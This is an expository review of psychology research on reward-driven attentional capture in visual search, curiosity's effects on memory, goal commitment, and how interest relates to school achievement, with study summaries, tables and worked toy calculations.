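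Stolicyn and colleagues found more varied patterns in the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. Valuing success less, believing less in one's control and minding mistakes more all slowed correct responses when the arrows conflicted. The first two changes also led to more mistakes, while minding mistakes more led to fewer. When the researchers combined minding mistakes more with either of the other changes, accuracy stayed normal. A patient with normal accuracy could therefore still have two problems whose effects on accuracy cancel out.

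This could explain why some studies find that depressed people are less accurate on the task, while others find that they are more accurate or no different. But because the model can produce all of these results, it needs an independent way to predict which patients will show which one, and patient data don't yet provide that. Stolicyn and colleagues used published results to set up the model, then simulated people instead of fitting it to individual patients. They chose the size of the changes in the memory task to lower accuracy by about ten points, so the lower accuracy doesn't test the model. They also haven't shown that a researcher could correctly estimate V₊ and α from a person's answers. They kept the cost of effort constant, although they acknowledged evidence that depression changes it too.

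They do propose a test using the brain's electrical response to feedback, which in the model depends on the gap between the expected and actual result. If two groups of patients are equally accurate on the memory task, the response should be weaker in those who have mainly lost pleasure than in those who mainly feel helpless. Most existing studies have found a weaker response in depression, but some have found a stronger one.

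Even a successful test would not show that depressed people's abilities are intact. Stolicyn and colleagues accept that brain changes may impair thinking directly in more severe cases, and that rumination may interrupt it. A patient who keeps returning to the same worry might try as hard as anyone and still lose track of the pattern. To find out which explanation applies, researchers could separately ask how much a patient would give for a reward that takes no work, how much she thinks trying harder would improve her score, and which of two tasks she prefers when both pay the same regardless of how well she does.

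## Visual search experiments on reward and attention

A depressed patient who keeps returning to the same worry has trouble concentrating on a test. Healthy people also attend to things that don't help them, sometimes because those things used to earn them money. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look for one item among several on a screen. They vary which items earned money earlier and keep the present task the same, to find out whether old rewards interfere with a new goal.

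### The priority map

Psychologists often describe attention in terms of a *priority map*, in which each location in view has a score and attention goes to the location with the highest. The score depends partly on the person's current goal, so road signs score highly for a driver looking for a turning. It also depends on how conspicuous something is, which is why a flashing billboard can distract her. Anderson (2021) describes a third influence, *selection history*, which includes whether something brought a reward or a punishment in the past and how often the person has searched for it.

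Suppose the three parts simply add up. A volunteer is looking for a diamond among three items, and she used to earn money for finding red ones.

| Item | Current goal | Conspicuousness | Selection history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Red circle | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Orange circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She looks at the red circle first, sees that it is the wrong shape and moves on to the diamond, which she finds slightly later as a result. If she had never earned money for red items, the red circle would score 1 and she would look at the diamond first. She would also look at the diamond first if caring more about finding it raised its score for the current goal from 4 to 6. The numbers are invented, and real scores presumably vary from moment to moment, so the red circle would score highest only some of the time.

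### Colours that used to pay

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, tested whether old rewards have this effect. On each of 1,008 training trials, 26 people saw six circles of different colours, one of which was red or green. They had to find that circle and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents if the circle was red and 1 cent if it was green. For the other half, the amounts were reversed. Nobody told them this.

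The payments then stopped, and participants had to find the odd shape, such as a diamond among circles. This shape was never red or green, and the researchers told participants to ignore colour. On half the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. People took an average of 665 milliseconds when neither colour was present, 673 when the less rewarded colour was present and 681 when the more rewarded one was. The more rewarded colour slowed them by 16 milliseconds, or about 2.4%. They did not make more errors.

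Red and green didn't help people find the odd shape, so their current goal doesn't explain the delay. Conspicuousness doesn't explain it either, because the odd shape stood out most, and red and green did not slow eight people who had not done the training. The delay averaged 16 milliseconds, which could come from long delays on a few trials or short ones on many. Even the fastest quarter of responses were slower when the colour that had paid more was present, which suggests that it distracted people fairly consistently.

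A second group of 24 people had only 240 training trials, with rewards twice as large. The better-paid colour slowed them by 15 milliseconds. Nineteen of them repeated the search 4 to 21 days later without more training, and the colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds. This group was also especially slow to respond when the odd shape appeared where the better-paid colour had been on the previous trial. The researchers took this as a sign that attention had gone to the distractor and then moved away from it.

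People who could remember more coloured squares in a separate memory test were less distracted (r = −0.47 in both groups). With 26 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7, but finding it twice makes chance a less likely explanation. Perhaps whatever allows people to hold more in mind also helps them ignore things that used to earn them rewards. More impulsive people were more distracted in the first group, but not in the second.

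### Reward or a habit of searching

Participants had been paid for finding red and green, but they had also searched for those colours hundreds of times and might have kept looking for them out of habit. In 1977, Shiffrin and Schneider reported that after long practice at finding a certain letter, people's attention still went to it when it no longer mattered.

Anderson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving ten people the long training for a flat fee of $25. The old target colours did not slow them, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect. In 2016, Sha and Jiang found that old target colours slowed people about as much after unrewarded training as after rewarded training.

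In *On the value-dependence of value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson and Halpern (2017) responded with three experiments of 40 people each. In the last one, only the target colour changed between training and test, which made it as easy as possible for people to keep searching for the old colour.

| Experiment | Rewarded training? | People | Slowing from the former target colour |
|---|---|---|---|
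| Anderson and colleagues, long training | Yes | 26 | 16 ms (better-paid colour), 8 ms (other colour) |
| Anderson and colleagues, short training | Yes | 24 | 15 ms, 8 ms |
| Anderson and colleagues, long training | No | 10 | None |
| Anderson and Halpern, short training | Yes | 40 | 10 ms, 1 ms |
| Anderson and Halpern, short training | No | 40 | None |
| Anderson and Halpern, similar training and test | No | 40 | None |

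In the rewarded experiment, the higher-paying colour slowed people more than the other colour did (p = 0.027). This is the most useful comparison because people had searched for both colours equally often. The higher-paying colour also slowed people more than former target colours did after unrewarded training (p = 0.025). Anderson and Halpern reanalysed the 2011 data and found a similar difference between the two colours (p = 0.034).

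All these results are only just significant, though. Anderson and Halpern calculated that an experiment with 40 people would detect the difference between the two colours only about 55% of the time, so Sha and Jiang could easily have missed it. The rewarded group and the first unrewarded group also came from different universities, so payment was not the only difference between them.

Sha and Jiang's participants earned a bonus of $2 to $4, compared with about $13 in Anderson and Halpern's experiment, and Sha and Jiang's unrewarded training lasted 768 trials instead of 240. The longer training may have created a stronger habit. If so, both sides could be right, with rewards changing attention quickly and enough practice changing it without them. Our barrister has spent twenty years being paid to find weak points in people's stories, so the practice or the pay could affect what she notices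 as a mediator.

Uncertainty may also affect attention. In *Manipulating the reliability of target color information modulates value driven attentional capture*, Massa, Crotty and colleagues gave people advance cues about the target's colour, some of them unreliable. Colours with unreliable cues later distracted people more than colours with reliable ones, but the size of the earlier reward made no difference.

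During Anderson and Halpern's training, people responded no faster to the better-paid colour (568 milliseconds) than to the other (564), although it earned them more than twice as much on average. They couldn't know which colour would appear next, so they couldn't save their effort for the better one. The rewards affected their speed only later, when paying attention to the colour didn't help them.

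### Signals that were never targets

Experiments can also separate reward from a habit of searching by using a colour that people never have to find. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* (Mike Le Pelley and colleagues, 2015) describes such an experiment. Participants always searched for a shape. On some trials, another item had a colour that signalled how much they could earn for a fast, correct answer. They responded more slowly when the colour signalled a high reward, even though this could lose them that reward.

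Participants had never searched for the colour, so a habit of searching for it can't explain this. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* argues that people learn to attend to a signal of reward much as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In later versions of the experiment, looking at the signal cancelled the payment, yet participants who knew this still looked at it.

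However, the colour indicated how much reward a trial offered, so participants may have wanted that information. *Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search* (2019) tested this by stopping the rewards, which made the colours uninformative. The high-reward colour remained as distracting as before, relative to the low-reward one. A habit of seeking information might have continued for a while, but it should have weakened once there was nothing to learn.

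The effect does not always last. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) had 18 people earn money for finding colours and then search for a white shape. A single coloured item among the white ones slowed them by 73 milliseconds if its colour had earned them more money and by 55 if it had earned them less. Most of the delay therefore occurred because the item stood out, and the additional effect of reward faded over several hundred unpaid trials. But Garre-Frutos, Ariza and González (2025) describe attention to signals of reward as particularly hard to extinguish, and researchers have found effects more than a year after training.

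A preregistered experiment suggests that people have to attend to a feature before its rewards affect them. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people to search for a diamond. The colour of a distractor determined whether their points for that trial would be multiplied by ten, but nobody told them this. Occasionally, one group had to report the colour of the distractor they had just seen, and the other had to report which side it had been on.

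The high-value colour slowed the group that reported colours by 10 milliseconds more than the low-value one did (95% interval 4 to 17). For the group that reported locations, the difference was 1 millisecond (−5 to 8). The two groups had the same rewards and were about equally aware of which colour had the higher reward, so differences in knowledge don't easily explain the result. The result depends on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), though the researchers had committed to it in advance. People who knew more about the colours were more distracted by the high-value one, and some of them may have looked at it deliberately.

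If this is right, shard theory's claim that past rewards shape what people notice needs a qualification, because a reward would change attention only to features the person was attending to at the time. The barrister might still notice contradictions in people's stories, because she used to look for them, but not the colour of the courtroom chairs, even if she won many cases there.

### How large and reliable the effect is

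Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues (2020) combined many such experiments in *Reward-Driven Distraction*. Garre-Frutos and colleagues report that the average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.48. The supplement to *Reward-Driven Distraction* lists 91 studies, of which 59 used visual search and 49 came from three laboratories. Le Pelley's laboratory found larger effects on average, partly because of its choice of tasks, according to the supplement.

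The figure of 0.35 measures the average delay relative to how much the delay varies between people, not how much the delay matters, so even a short delay can produce it. In the 2026 experiment, the group that reported colours had an effect of 0.36 from an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 milliseconds. If the delays were normally distributed, the high-value colour would have slowed about 64% of the group, and the other 36% would have been faster with it than with the low-value colour.

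Some of that variation is measurement error. Each person's delay is a small difference between two noisy averages, so a single test of response times is a poor basis for deciding that someone is especially distracted by old rewards. Anderson and Halpern note that eye movements have proved highly reliable and may have advantages over response times, because they show directly where a person looked.

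In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013) gave 16 people the usual training with colours, then had them search for shapes that also earned them money. The colours from training slowed them most when they could expect a high reward for the current target, whereas the toy example suggested that caring more about the current goal should protect people from distraction. The researchers suggest that the brain uses the same system to predict rewards and to direct attention to things that once brought them. This could be another reason why performance doesn't always improve with higher stakes.

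But the experiment was small, and the higher-paying colour was no more distracting than the other one. There was also no unrewarded group, so the researchers could not rule out that the colours distracted people because they were in the habit of searching for them. The title of *Cueing distractors is effective when the incentive to suppress is high* suggests that a strong incentive may help people who know in advance what to ignore.

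### Commitment to a chosen goal

Choosing a goal can have the opposite effect and make people notice less about the alternatives. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review evidence that people stick to a goal they have chosen even when a better one becomes available. In one experiment they describe, adults and children chose between two goals and then learned what each would require. They tended to keep their first choice, although they had not yet put anything into it.

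In another experiment, participants worked step by step towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently. They should sometimes have switched goals, but the longer they pursued one, the less they responded to changes in the value of the alternatives. They still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives, which suggests that they did not simply notice a better option and reject it.

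Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often useful. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can shop for it without reconsidering dinner at every restaurant she passes. She may not even notice the takeaway that would tempt her in the evening. People can also commit to goals with no obvious use. A child may concentrate hard on building a tower of blocks and then happily knock it down.

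This gives some support to the idea of a goal slot, since whichever goal a person selects seems to direct her attention. It doesn't show that every goal directs attention equally. Holton and colleagues suggest that commitment may be stronger for goals with abstract value, such as climbing a mountain, than for goals like satisfying hunger, but they leave this for future research.

They also distinguish two ways commitment could work. Choosing a goal might add a bonus to its value, or it might filter out information about other goals. A bonus would fit value-scaled deployment, because the person would value the goal more after choosing it, but a filter could help her concentrate without changing how much she values success.

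Either effect could disturb the anagram test, because the researcher uses the volunteer's choices to match the two payments. If the volunteer then works for the payment she chose last, she may do better simply because she chose it. The researcher can reduce this problem by randomly assigning one of the payments to each round and having the volunteer make her choices on another day.

### From a short delay to a worse decision

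The search experiments show that past rewards can direct a person's attention against her present goal, so changing the goal does not immediately change everything that guides her attention. But the participants still found the target, about as accurately as before. A mediator who took 2% longer to read each sentence would still mediate about as well.

Past rewards might matter more in reasoning than in visual search. The odd shape stays on the screen until the participant finds it or runs out of time, but a mediator gets no sign that she has missed a possible compromise. If a contradiction in one party's story distracts her at the wrong moment, she may never think of the offer that would have settled the case.

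There is little direct evidence that distractors associated with reward impair cognitive performance. *Reward-associated distractors can harm cognitive performance* reports two experiments in which people did mental arithmetic while distractors appeared. Reward-associated distractors worsened performance in the first experiment, but in the second, which was preregistered, they did so only when they appeared early in the sum. *Do Reward-Related Distractors Impair Cognitive Performance? Perhaps Not* (Rusz, Bijleveld and Kompier, 2019) tested the effect on tasks that require cognitive control and suggests that such distractors may not impair performance.

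The effect may also depend on the setting. Some early experiments that rewarded people for more complex stimuli, such as faces and words, found no distraction once the stimuli had become irrelevant. *Value-Driven Attentional Priority is Context Specific* (Anderson, 2015) argues that rewards from one context do not necessarily affect attention in another, so the barrister might be less distracted in a mediation room than in court. *Learned cognitive control counteracts value-driven attentional capture* (Walle, Druey and Hübner, 2023) suggests that people can also learn to resist the distraction. However, *Working Memory Load Enhances the Attentional Capture of Low Reward History* (Wu, Li and Qu, 2019) found that colours with a history of low reward became more distracting when people had to remember digits at the same time, and mediators usually have to remember much more than that.

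Anderson and Halpern note that the distraction doesn't grow with the absolute size of the rewards and seems to depend more on which of several things paid best. Twenty years of fees may therefore not have a far greater effect than a few hundred payments of 5 cents, and we can't calculate the barrister's distraction by scaling up the 16 milliseconds in proportion to her income.

A more realistic experiment could use invoices. A researcher would pay some clerks for finding spelling mistakes and others for finding wrong sums for a month. She would then pay them all the same to look for invoices that had been paid twice, with spelling mistakes planted in half of the pages. If the first group missed more double payments on those pages than on the others, and the second group did not, the old rewards would have made their work less accurate, not just slower. But the clerks would also have become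 better at spotting the mistakes they were paid to find, so the researcher would still have to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of practice. The experiments with colours avoid this problem because people can recognise colours without training.

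## Experiments on curiosity and memory

A clerk who was paid to find spelling mistakes may keep noticing them. People also notice and remember many things that never earned them anything, because they are curious. *Curiosity* is a wish for information that need not serve any other aim. Someone may want to know the national flower of Spain, for example, without having any use for the answer. Psychologists have used questions like this to test whether people given the same task and instructions learn more when they are curious.

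### What people want to know

In 1994, George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from an *information gap*, a difference between what a person knows and what she wants to know. A little knowledge makes her want more, so the gap grows at first and then closes as she learns. Someone who has narrowed the composer of *Tosca* down to Verdi or Puccini may be desperate to find out which it was, while someone who has never heard of the opera doesn't wonder who wrote it.

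In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this with 19 students, who read 40 trivia questions, silently guessed the answers and rated their curiosity. They also gave the probability, P, that their guess was right. The curve that best fitted their ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

in standard deviations from each person's average. Predicted curiosity is −0.49 for someone who has no idea, 0.51 for someone who gives her guess an even chance and −0.88 for someone who is certain. People were therefore most curious when they half knew the answer, as Loewenstein's theory predicts.

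Another account is that curiosity encourages people to collect information that may be useful later. Kang and colleagues compare it to the "novelty bonus" that makes some learning programs try options they haven't explored. Agrawal and colleagues' model of boredom gives exploration a similar value. This account seems to fit trivia poorly, since few people will ever need to know Spain's national flower, but a supporter could answer that people can't tell in advance which facts will matter.

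A third possibility is that people follow *learning progress*, meaning they prefer tasks on which they are improving. This differs from a preference for uncertainty when there is nothing to learn. A roulette wheel is as unpredictable after a thousand spins as after ten, so a person who sought uncertainty would keep watching it long after a person who followed progress had left.

### A task that nobody could learn

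Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people a choice between four learning tasks. Each task had its own family of cartoon monsters, and participants guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the food they liked. The second family also differed in an irrelevant feature, and in the third, preferences depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, preferences were random, which made the task impossible to learn.

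After 15 tries at each family, participants chose freely for 250 rounds. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and said there would be a test. They told the other 186 to choose whichever they liked. Those with the learning goal spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, while the others preferred the easiest one (33%). The goal still helped on average, since 45% of those who had it mastered all three learnable families, compared with 28% of the others.

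Ten and colleagues modelled the value of choosing a family as

value = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × recent progress

where accuracy covers the last 15 tries and progress is the improvement from the earlier to the later part of them. Suppose a participant has got half the random monsters right throughout, but has improved from 50% to 70% on the third family, an average of about 60%. If she only looks for whatever she gets wrong most often (w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0), the random family is worth −0.5 and the third family −0.6, so she chooses the random one. If she follows progress (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), the values are 0 and 0.2, and she chooses the family she can learn.

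For more than 70% of participants in each group, a model with both terms explained their choices better than a model with either one alone. Ten and colleagues then compared people who mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought out errors. Both preferred difficult families, but the progress followers spent less of their time on the random one, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error seekers. Tracking progress may have caused this difference, but the researchers inferred who was tracking progress from people's choices, and fast learners have more progress to follow. Young children seem to choose this way too. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds preferred games that were newer to them and offered more progress.

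Two people with the same goal can therefore try equally hard and learn different amounts, because one of them is working on something that can't be learned. In Shenhav and colleagues' terms, they exert control equally strongly but direct it at different things.

### Remembering the answers

To study how curiosity affects memory, psychologists usually have people read a trivia question, rate their curiosity, wait a few seconds and then see the answer. Later they test whether people remember it. In Kang and colleagues' second experiment, 16 students did this, and 12 came back 11 to 16 days later after a surprise invitation. Among questions they had first answered wrongly, they remembered the answers much better for the third they were most curious about than for the third they were least curious about (d = 1.11). In another experiment, students had to use up scarce tokens or wait to see an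 answer. They did so more often when they were more curious, so their ratings evidently reflected how much they valued seeing the answer.

Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*, added a test of whether curiosity also improves memory for other things. They chose 112 questions for each participant, half of which she was curious about, and left out any she was sure she could answer. During the 14-second wait for each answer, she saw a stranger's face and judged whether that person was likely to know the answer. They tested 19 people about an hour after they had seen the questions in a brain scanner, and another 28 the next day.

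| What people remembered | High curiosity | Low curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, about an hour later | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Answers, next day | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| Faces, about an hour later | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Faces, next day | 39.6% | 38.0% |

The figures for faces are the percentage of earlier faces people correctly recognised minus the percentage of new faces they wrongly thought they had seen. The advantage for answers was large both times, but the advantage for faces was small, and the next day it was significant only for faces people were confident about.

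Other researchers have replicated the result for answers. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they had been more curious about and 40% of the others (d = 1.94). *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory* tested younger and older adults and found that curiosity had a large effect on memory for answers (partial eta squared 0.35) and a much smaller one on memory for faces (0.05). Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect accounts for after excluding variation due to the other effects.

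*Consequences of curiosity for recognition memory in younger and older adults* (Swirsky and Spaniol, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 102 people took a recognition test. The more curious people had been about a question, the more likely they were to recognise the right answer the next day. Curiosity also made older people less likely to accept a similar wrong answer, such as "toad" for "frog". The paper also cites a meta-analysis of motivation and age, in which curiosity and social rewards affected older adults' memory more, while younger adults responded more to money.

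Being curious about a particular question seems to help memory whether or not the person is generally curious. *Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age* reports experiments with younger and older adults in which people's general curiosity did not predict how much their memory benefited.

### Faces and school facts

Gruber and colleagues suggest that if curiosity improves memory for whatever is nearby, a teacher could ask an intriguing question and then teach something dull. They think dopamine may be responsible for the effect. Questions that made people curious produced more activity in the midbrain, where many dopamine cells are, and in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to expected rewards. People whose midbrain activity was more closely related to their memory for faces they saw while curious had a larger memory advantage for those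 faces.

Later experiments cast doubt on the teacher's plan. Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, found that curiosity improved memory for faces only if they appeared shortly after the question. In *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, people saw school facts alongside trivia questions that researchers had classified in advance as interesting or dull. They remembered about 4 or 5 percentage points fewer of the facts that came with interesting questions, whether the facts appeared early or late in the wait for the answer, or after it.

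Perhaps people can take in a face while thinking about a question, but a school fact competes with the question for their attention. It is much better established that curiosity helps people remember the answer itself than that it improves learning in general.

### Half-known answers

The inverted U in Kang and colleagues' data suggests that people are most curious about what they half know. In the memory experiments, they may therefore remember those answers better because of what they already knew, rather than because they were curious. Someone who follows opera, for example, has several facts to connect with the name Puccini. People also tend to know more about subjects that have interested them for years, which makes the effects of interest and knowledge even harder to separate.

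Several researchers have tried to allow for this. Kang and colleagues still found an effect of curiosity after controlling for people's confidence in their guesses, as did Swirsky and Spaniol. In *Hippocampal convergence*, the effect remained after controlling for how likely people thought they were to know the answer. The University of Amsterdam's *curiosity at work* (2025), a summary of research with 10- to 12-year-olds, also reports a benefit of curiosity beyond the effect of what the children already knew. Gruber and colleagues removed only the questions that people were sure they could answer, so half-known answers could remain.

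However, confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. In *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning*, Wade and Kidd (2019) had 87 people guess the answers to 100 questions and rate how close they thought each guess was. Three assistants, who could look things up, then rated how close the guesses were. The two ratings were only weakly correlated (r = 0.25), so controlling for confidence can leave much of a person's knowledge uncontrolled.

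Wade and Kidd analysed only wrong guesses that people knew or suspected were wrong. Curiosity depended more on how close people thought their guesses were (r = 0.23) than on how close they really were (r = 0.09). Curiosity and actual closeness predicted about equally well whether people later remembered the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplied the odds of remembering by about 1.3, which would raise a 60% chance of remembering to 66%.

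The benefit is therefore probably not just an effect of prior knowledge, though it may be smaller than it appears from the raw recall rates. But the closeness of a guess doesn't measure everything a person knows. One of Wade and Kidd's questions is which president the blueberry jelly bean was made for. A participant might guess the wrong president and still remember, when she sees Reagan's name, that he was known for eating jelly beans. That knowledge would help her learn the answer even though it didn't make her guess any closer.

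### Paying people to remember dull answers

If people remember interesting answers better because they value them more, paying them to remember dull answers should reduce the difference. Suppose someone's chance of remembering an answer is 1 − e^(−s), where s is the control she exerts, and each unit of control reduces her net benefit by 1. If remembering the answer is worth V to her, and V is at least 1, her best choice of s gives her a 1 − 1/V chance of remembering it. If interesting answers are worth 2.5 to her and dull ones 1.5, she remembers 60% of the interesting answers and 33% of the dull ones. Adding a payment worth 2 for each answer she remembers, interesting or dull, raises these to 78% and 71%, so the gap falls from 27 percentage points to about 6. Value-scaled deployment therefore predicts that payment will narrow the gap, but not necessarily close it.

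Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011), in *Money enhances memory consolidation*, found that money improved memory mainly for the answers to uninteresting questions. They gave 45 students trivia questions and offered some of them €0.25 for each correct guess. A week later, students without the offer remembered 25% of the answers to uninteresting questions and 55% of the answers to interesting ones, while those with the offer remembered 45% and 59%. Other people who memorised the answers without the questions did about equally well on both kinds, so the interesting answers were not simply easier words to remember.

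But the students earned money for guessing correctly, not for remembering, and they did not expect a memory test. Twenty other people had rated how interesting the questions were, so a question could count as dull even if it fascinated the student who answered it.

Experiments that paid people for remembering had a different result. In a master's thesis, *The Combined Influence of Reward and Curiosity on Memory*, Madmon (2017) had 50 students study trivia answers for a test a week later, with payment for half of them. Money improved memory whether or not the students were curious. In two experiments in *Motivation to Learn* (2019), curiosity also helped people remember answers for a week, and rewards for remembering did not undermine this benefit. Meliss showed people magic tricks and paid some of them for a judgement task, not for remembering the tricks. Curiosity and money still each improved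 memory, with no sign that either changed the other's effect. However, in *A Common Currency of Motivation* (2025), another master's thesis, the effect of curiosity depended on the reward at only some levels of payment.

In the second experiment in *Motivation to Learn*, people could also decide how long to study each answer. They spent longer on answers they were curious about, although they were told to learn them all. This is direct evidence against the idea that people apply their abilities equally to any goal. The extra time did not explain why they remembered those answers better, so they may also have concentrated harder, or curiosity may have helped memory in some way that doesn't depend on effort.

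Choosing between value-scaled deployment and content-dependent competence is harder. If payment leaves the gap unchanged, interest seems to have an effect that money can't replace. But the payments may have been too small to reduce the gap noticeably, and an experiment with 50 people could easily miss a modest reduction.

Curiosity and payment also give people different goals. A curious person wants to find out the answer and meets that goal as soon as it appears, whereas the payment is for remembering it a week later. *The Role of Interest in Memory for Trivia Questions* (2019) found that interest in a question was related to memory mostly through interest in the answer, so how interesting people find the answer may matter more than how much they wanted it.

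A researcher could test this by making interesting and dull answers equally valuable to remember. The researcher would find one interesting and one dull question about which a volunteer knows equally little, show the volunteer both answers and ask which one they would rather be sure of remembering next week. If the volunteer picks the interesting one, the researcher would raise the payment for remembering the dull one until the volunteer has no preference. Value-scaled deployment predicts that, over many such pairs, the volunteer would remember both kinds of answer equally often. If the volunteer still remembered more of the interesting answers, the value of remembering them would not explain the difference.

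## Long-term studies of interests and knowledge

A person who remembers a few more of the answers that interest her will know little more after a week, but after twenty years she may know a great deal about football and almost nothing about theatre. Psychologists can't follow this process with trivia questions, so they have compared people's interests with what they know, sometimes measuring both year after year. Their results are relevant to the student who recognises regression to the mean in football but not in theatre, because Nisbett and colleagues thought that knowledge explained the difference.

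### Ability invested in subjects

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized knowledge*, the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. A puzzle made of abstract shapes mostly tests fluid intelligence, while a question about contract law mostly tests crystallized knowledge. According to Cattell's investment theory, people build up crystallized knowledge in the particular subjects to which they apply their fluid intelligence.

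In a very simple version of the theory, a person's knowledge of a subject is

K = G × h

where G is her general ability and h is the number of hours she has spent on the subject. Suppose one student has an ability of 1.2 and spends 800 hours on law and 200 on theatre. Another has an ability of 1.0 and spends 300 hours on law and 700 on theatre. The first ends up with 960 units of legal knowledge and 240 of theatrical knowledge, and the second with 300 and 700. The first student learns faster whatever she studies, but the second knows almost three times as much about theatre.

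Phillip Ackerman added personality and interests to the theory to help explain where people apply their ability. Roughly, someone who enjoys thinking may spend more time on learning of every kind, while someone who loves the stage spends more time on theatre.

Von Stumm and Ackerman (2013), in *Investment and intellect*, reviewed research on what they call investment traits, which affect when, where and how people put time and effort into their intellect. They found 34 such traits, sorted them into eight groups, and compared them with adults' acquired knowledge, academic performance and college entry tests. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.58, with an average of 0.30. People who score higher on these traits therefore tend to know more. But many of the traits describe a general appetite for thinking, so they help explain how much a person learns overall more than why she learns law rather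 than theatre.

### Interest and school achievement

*Interest as a predictor of academic achievement* (Schiefele, Krapp and Winteler, 1992) combined 121 samples of pupils from 18 countries, including only studies of interest in a particular school subject. The average correlation between interest and achievement was about 0.30, the same as for investment traits.

A correlation of 0.30 means that interest accounts for 9% of the variation in achievement (0.30² = 0.09). If both follow a bell curve, about 60% of pupils with above-average interest also have above-average achievement, compared with 40% of other pupils. Schiefele and colleagues report that cognitive abilities usually account for up to half of the variation. Interest is therefore a fairly weak guide to how well a particular pupil is doing.

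The correlations varied widely, from −0.08 among 49 girls studying biology to 0.67 in one national sample of final-year science pupils. Some are probably too low because the pupils' interests were too similar. Students who have all chosen to major in chemistry, for example, tend to like it, so their interest varies little. If the correlation is 0.50 among pupils in general, it falls to about 0.28 in a group whose interest varies only half as much. Correlations can also be lower when achievement is measured broadly. In a 1965 review that Schiefele and colleagues summarise, interest correlated at most 0.30 with overall grades but up to 0.70 with performance in specific courses.

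Other correlations may be too high. More than half came from a single international project, whose questionnaires on mathematics and foreign languages measured interest partly by asking about grades and plans for further education. A pupil with good grades would score higher on interest even if she found the subject dull.

Diligence and a positive attitude to school in general might also lead a pupil both to do well in mathematics and to say she likes it. In *Evidence for a positive relation between interest and achievement*, Jansen, Lüdtke and Schroeders (2016) used data on 39,192 ninth-graders in five school subjects to compare pupils with one another and to compare each pupil's own subjects. Pupils tended to do better in the subjects that interested them more, even after the researchers allowed for general cognitive ability. General diligence can't explain why the same pupil does better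 in physics than in German, but she may like physics because she is good at it.

### Does interest or achievement come first?

To find out which comes first, researchers have to measure interest and achievement more than once. Murayama, Pekrun and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting long-term growth in students' mathematics achievement*, followed German pupils from grade 5 to grade 10 and described each pupil's progress with the curve

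score = start + total growth × (1 − e^(−0.06x))

where x is the number of years since the first test. Pupils improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and would reach their total growth only if they kept learning forever.

Intelligence strongly predicted pupils' initial scores, but not how much they improved. Intrinsic motivation, which means working at mathematics out of interest, did not predict scores in grade 7, but pupils who had more of it in that grade improved more by grade 10. Pupils who tried to connect new material with what they already knew also improved more.

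This may sound as if interest matters more than intelligence in the long run, but the effect was small. A pupil whose intrinsic motivation was one standard deviation higher had 4.51 points more total growth. By grade 10, three years later, this comes to

4.51 × (1 − e^(−0.18)) ≈ 0.74 points

while a typical pupil gained about 20 points over the same period. The result was also only just significant, and intrinsic motivation in grade 5 did not significantly predict growth. Intelligence may matter more for growth than the analysis suggests, because the researchers controlled for the type of school. Pupils in Germany's more academic schools improved faster, and if intelligence helps a child get into one, controlling for school type hides part of its effect.

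There is more evidence for an effect in the other direction. In 29 longitudinal studies with about 73,000 schoolchildren, earlier achievement predicted later motivation almost twice as strongly as earlier motivation predicted later achievement. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, after adjusting for each child's earlier achievement or motivation, whichever was being predicted.

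| Kind of motivation | Effect of achievement on later motivation | Effect of motivation on later achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's own ability | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Interest, enjoyment, goals and similar motives | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All kinds together | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The result in the first row partly reflects how belief in one's ability is measured, since questionnaires often ask pupils whether they get good marks. In the second row, achievement had a small effect on later motivation, but the effect of motivation on later achievement was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.03). That row combines interest with several other motives, so interest alone could still have a modest effect.

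Most longitudinal studies of schoolchildren have found that motivation and achievement each predict the other. Nine of the 47 studies in one set did not, and in six of those nine only achievement predicted later motivation. Researchers who followed 1,199 third-graders for a year and a half also found that grades predicted later interest in the subject, but not the reverse.

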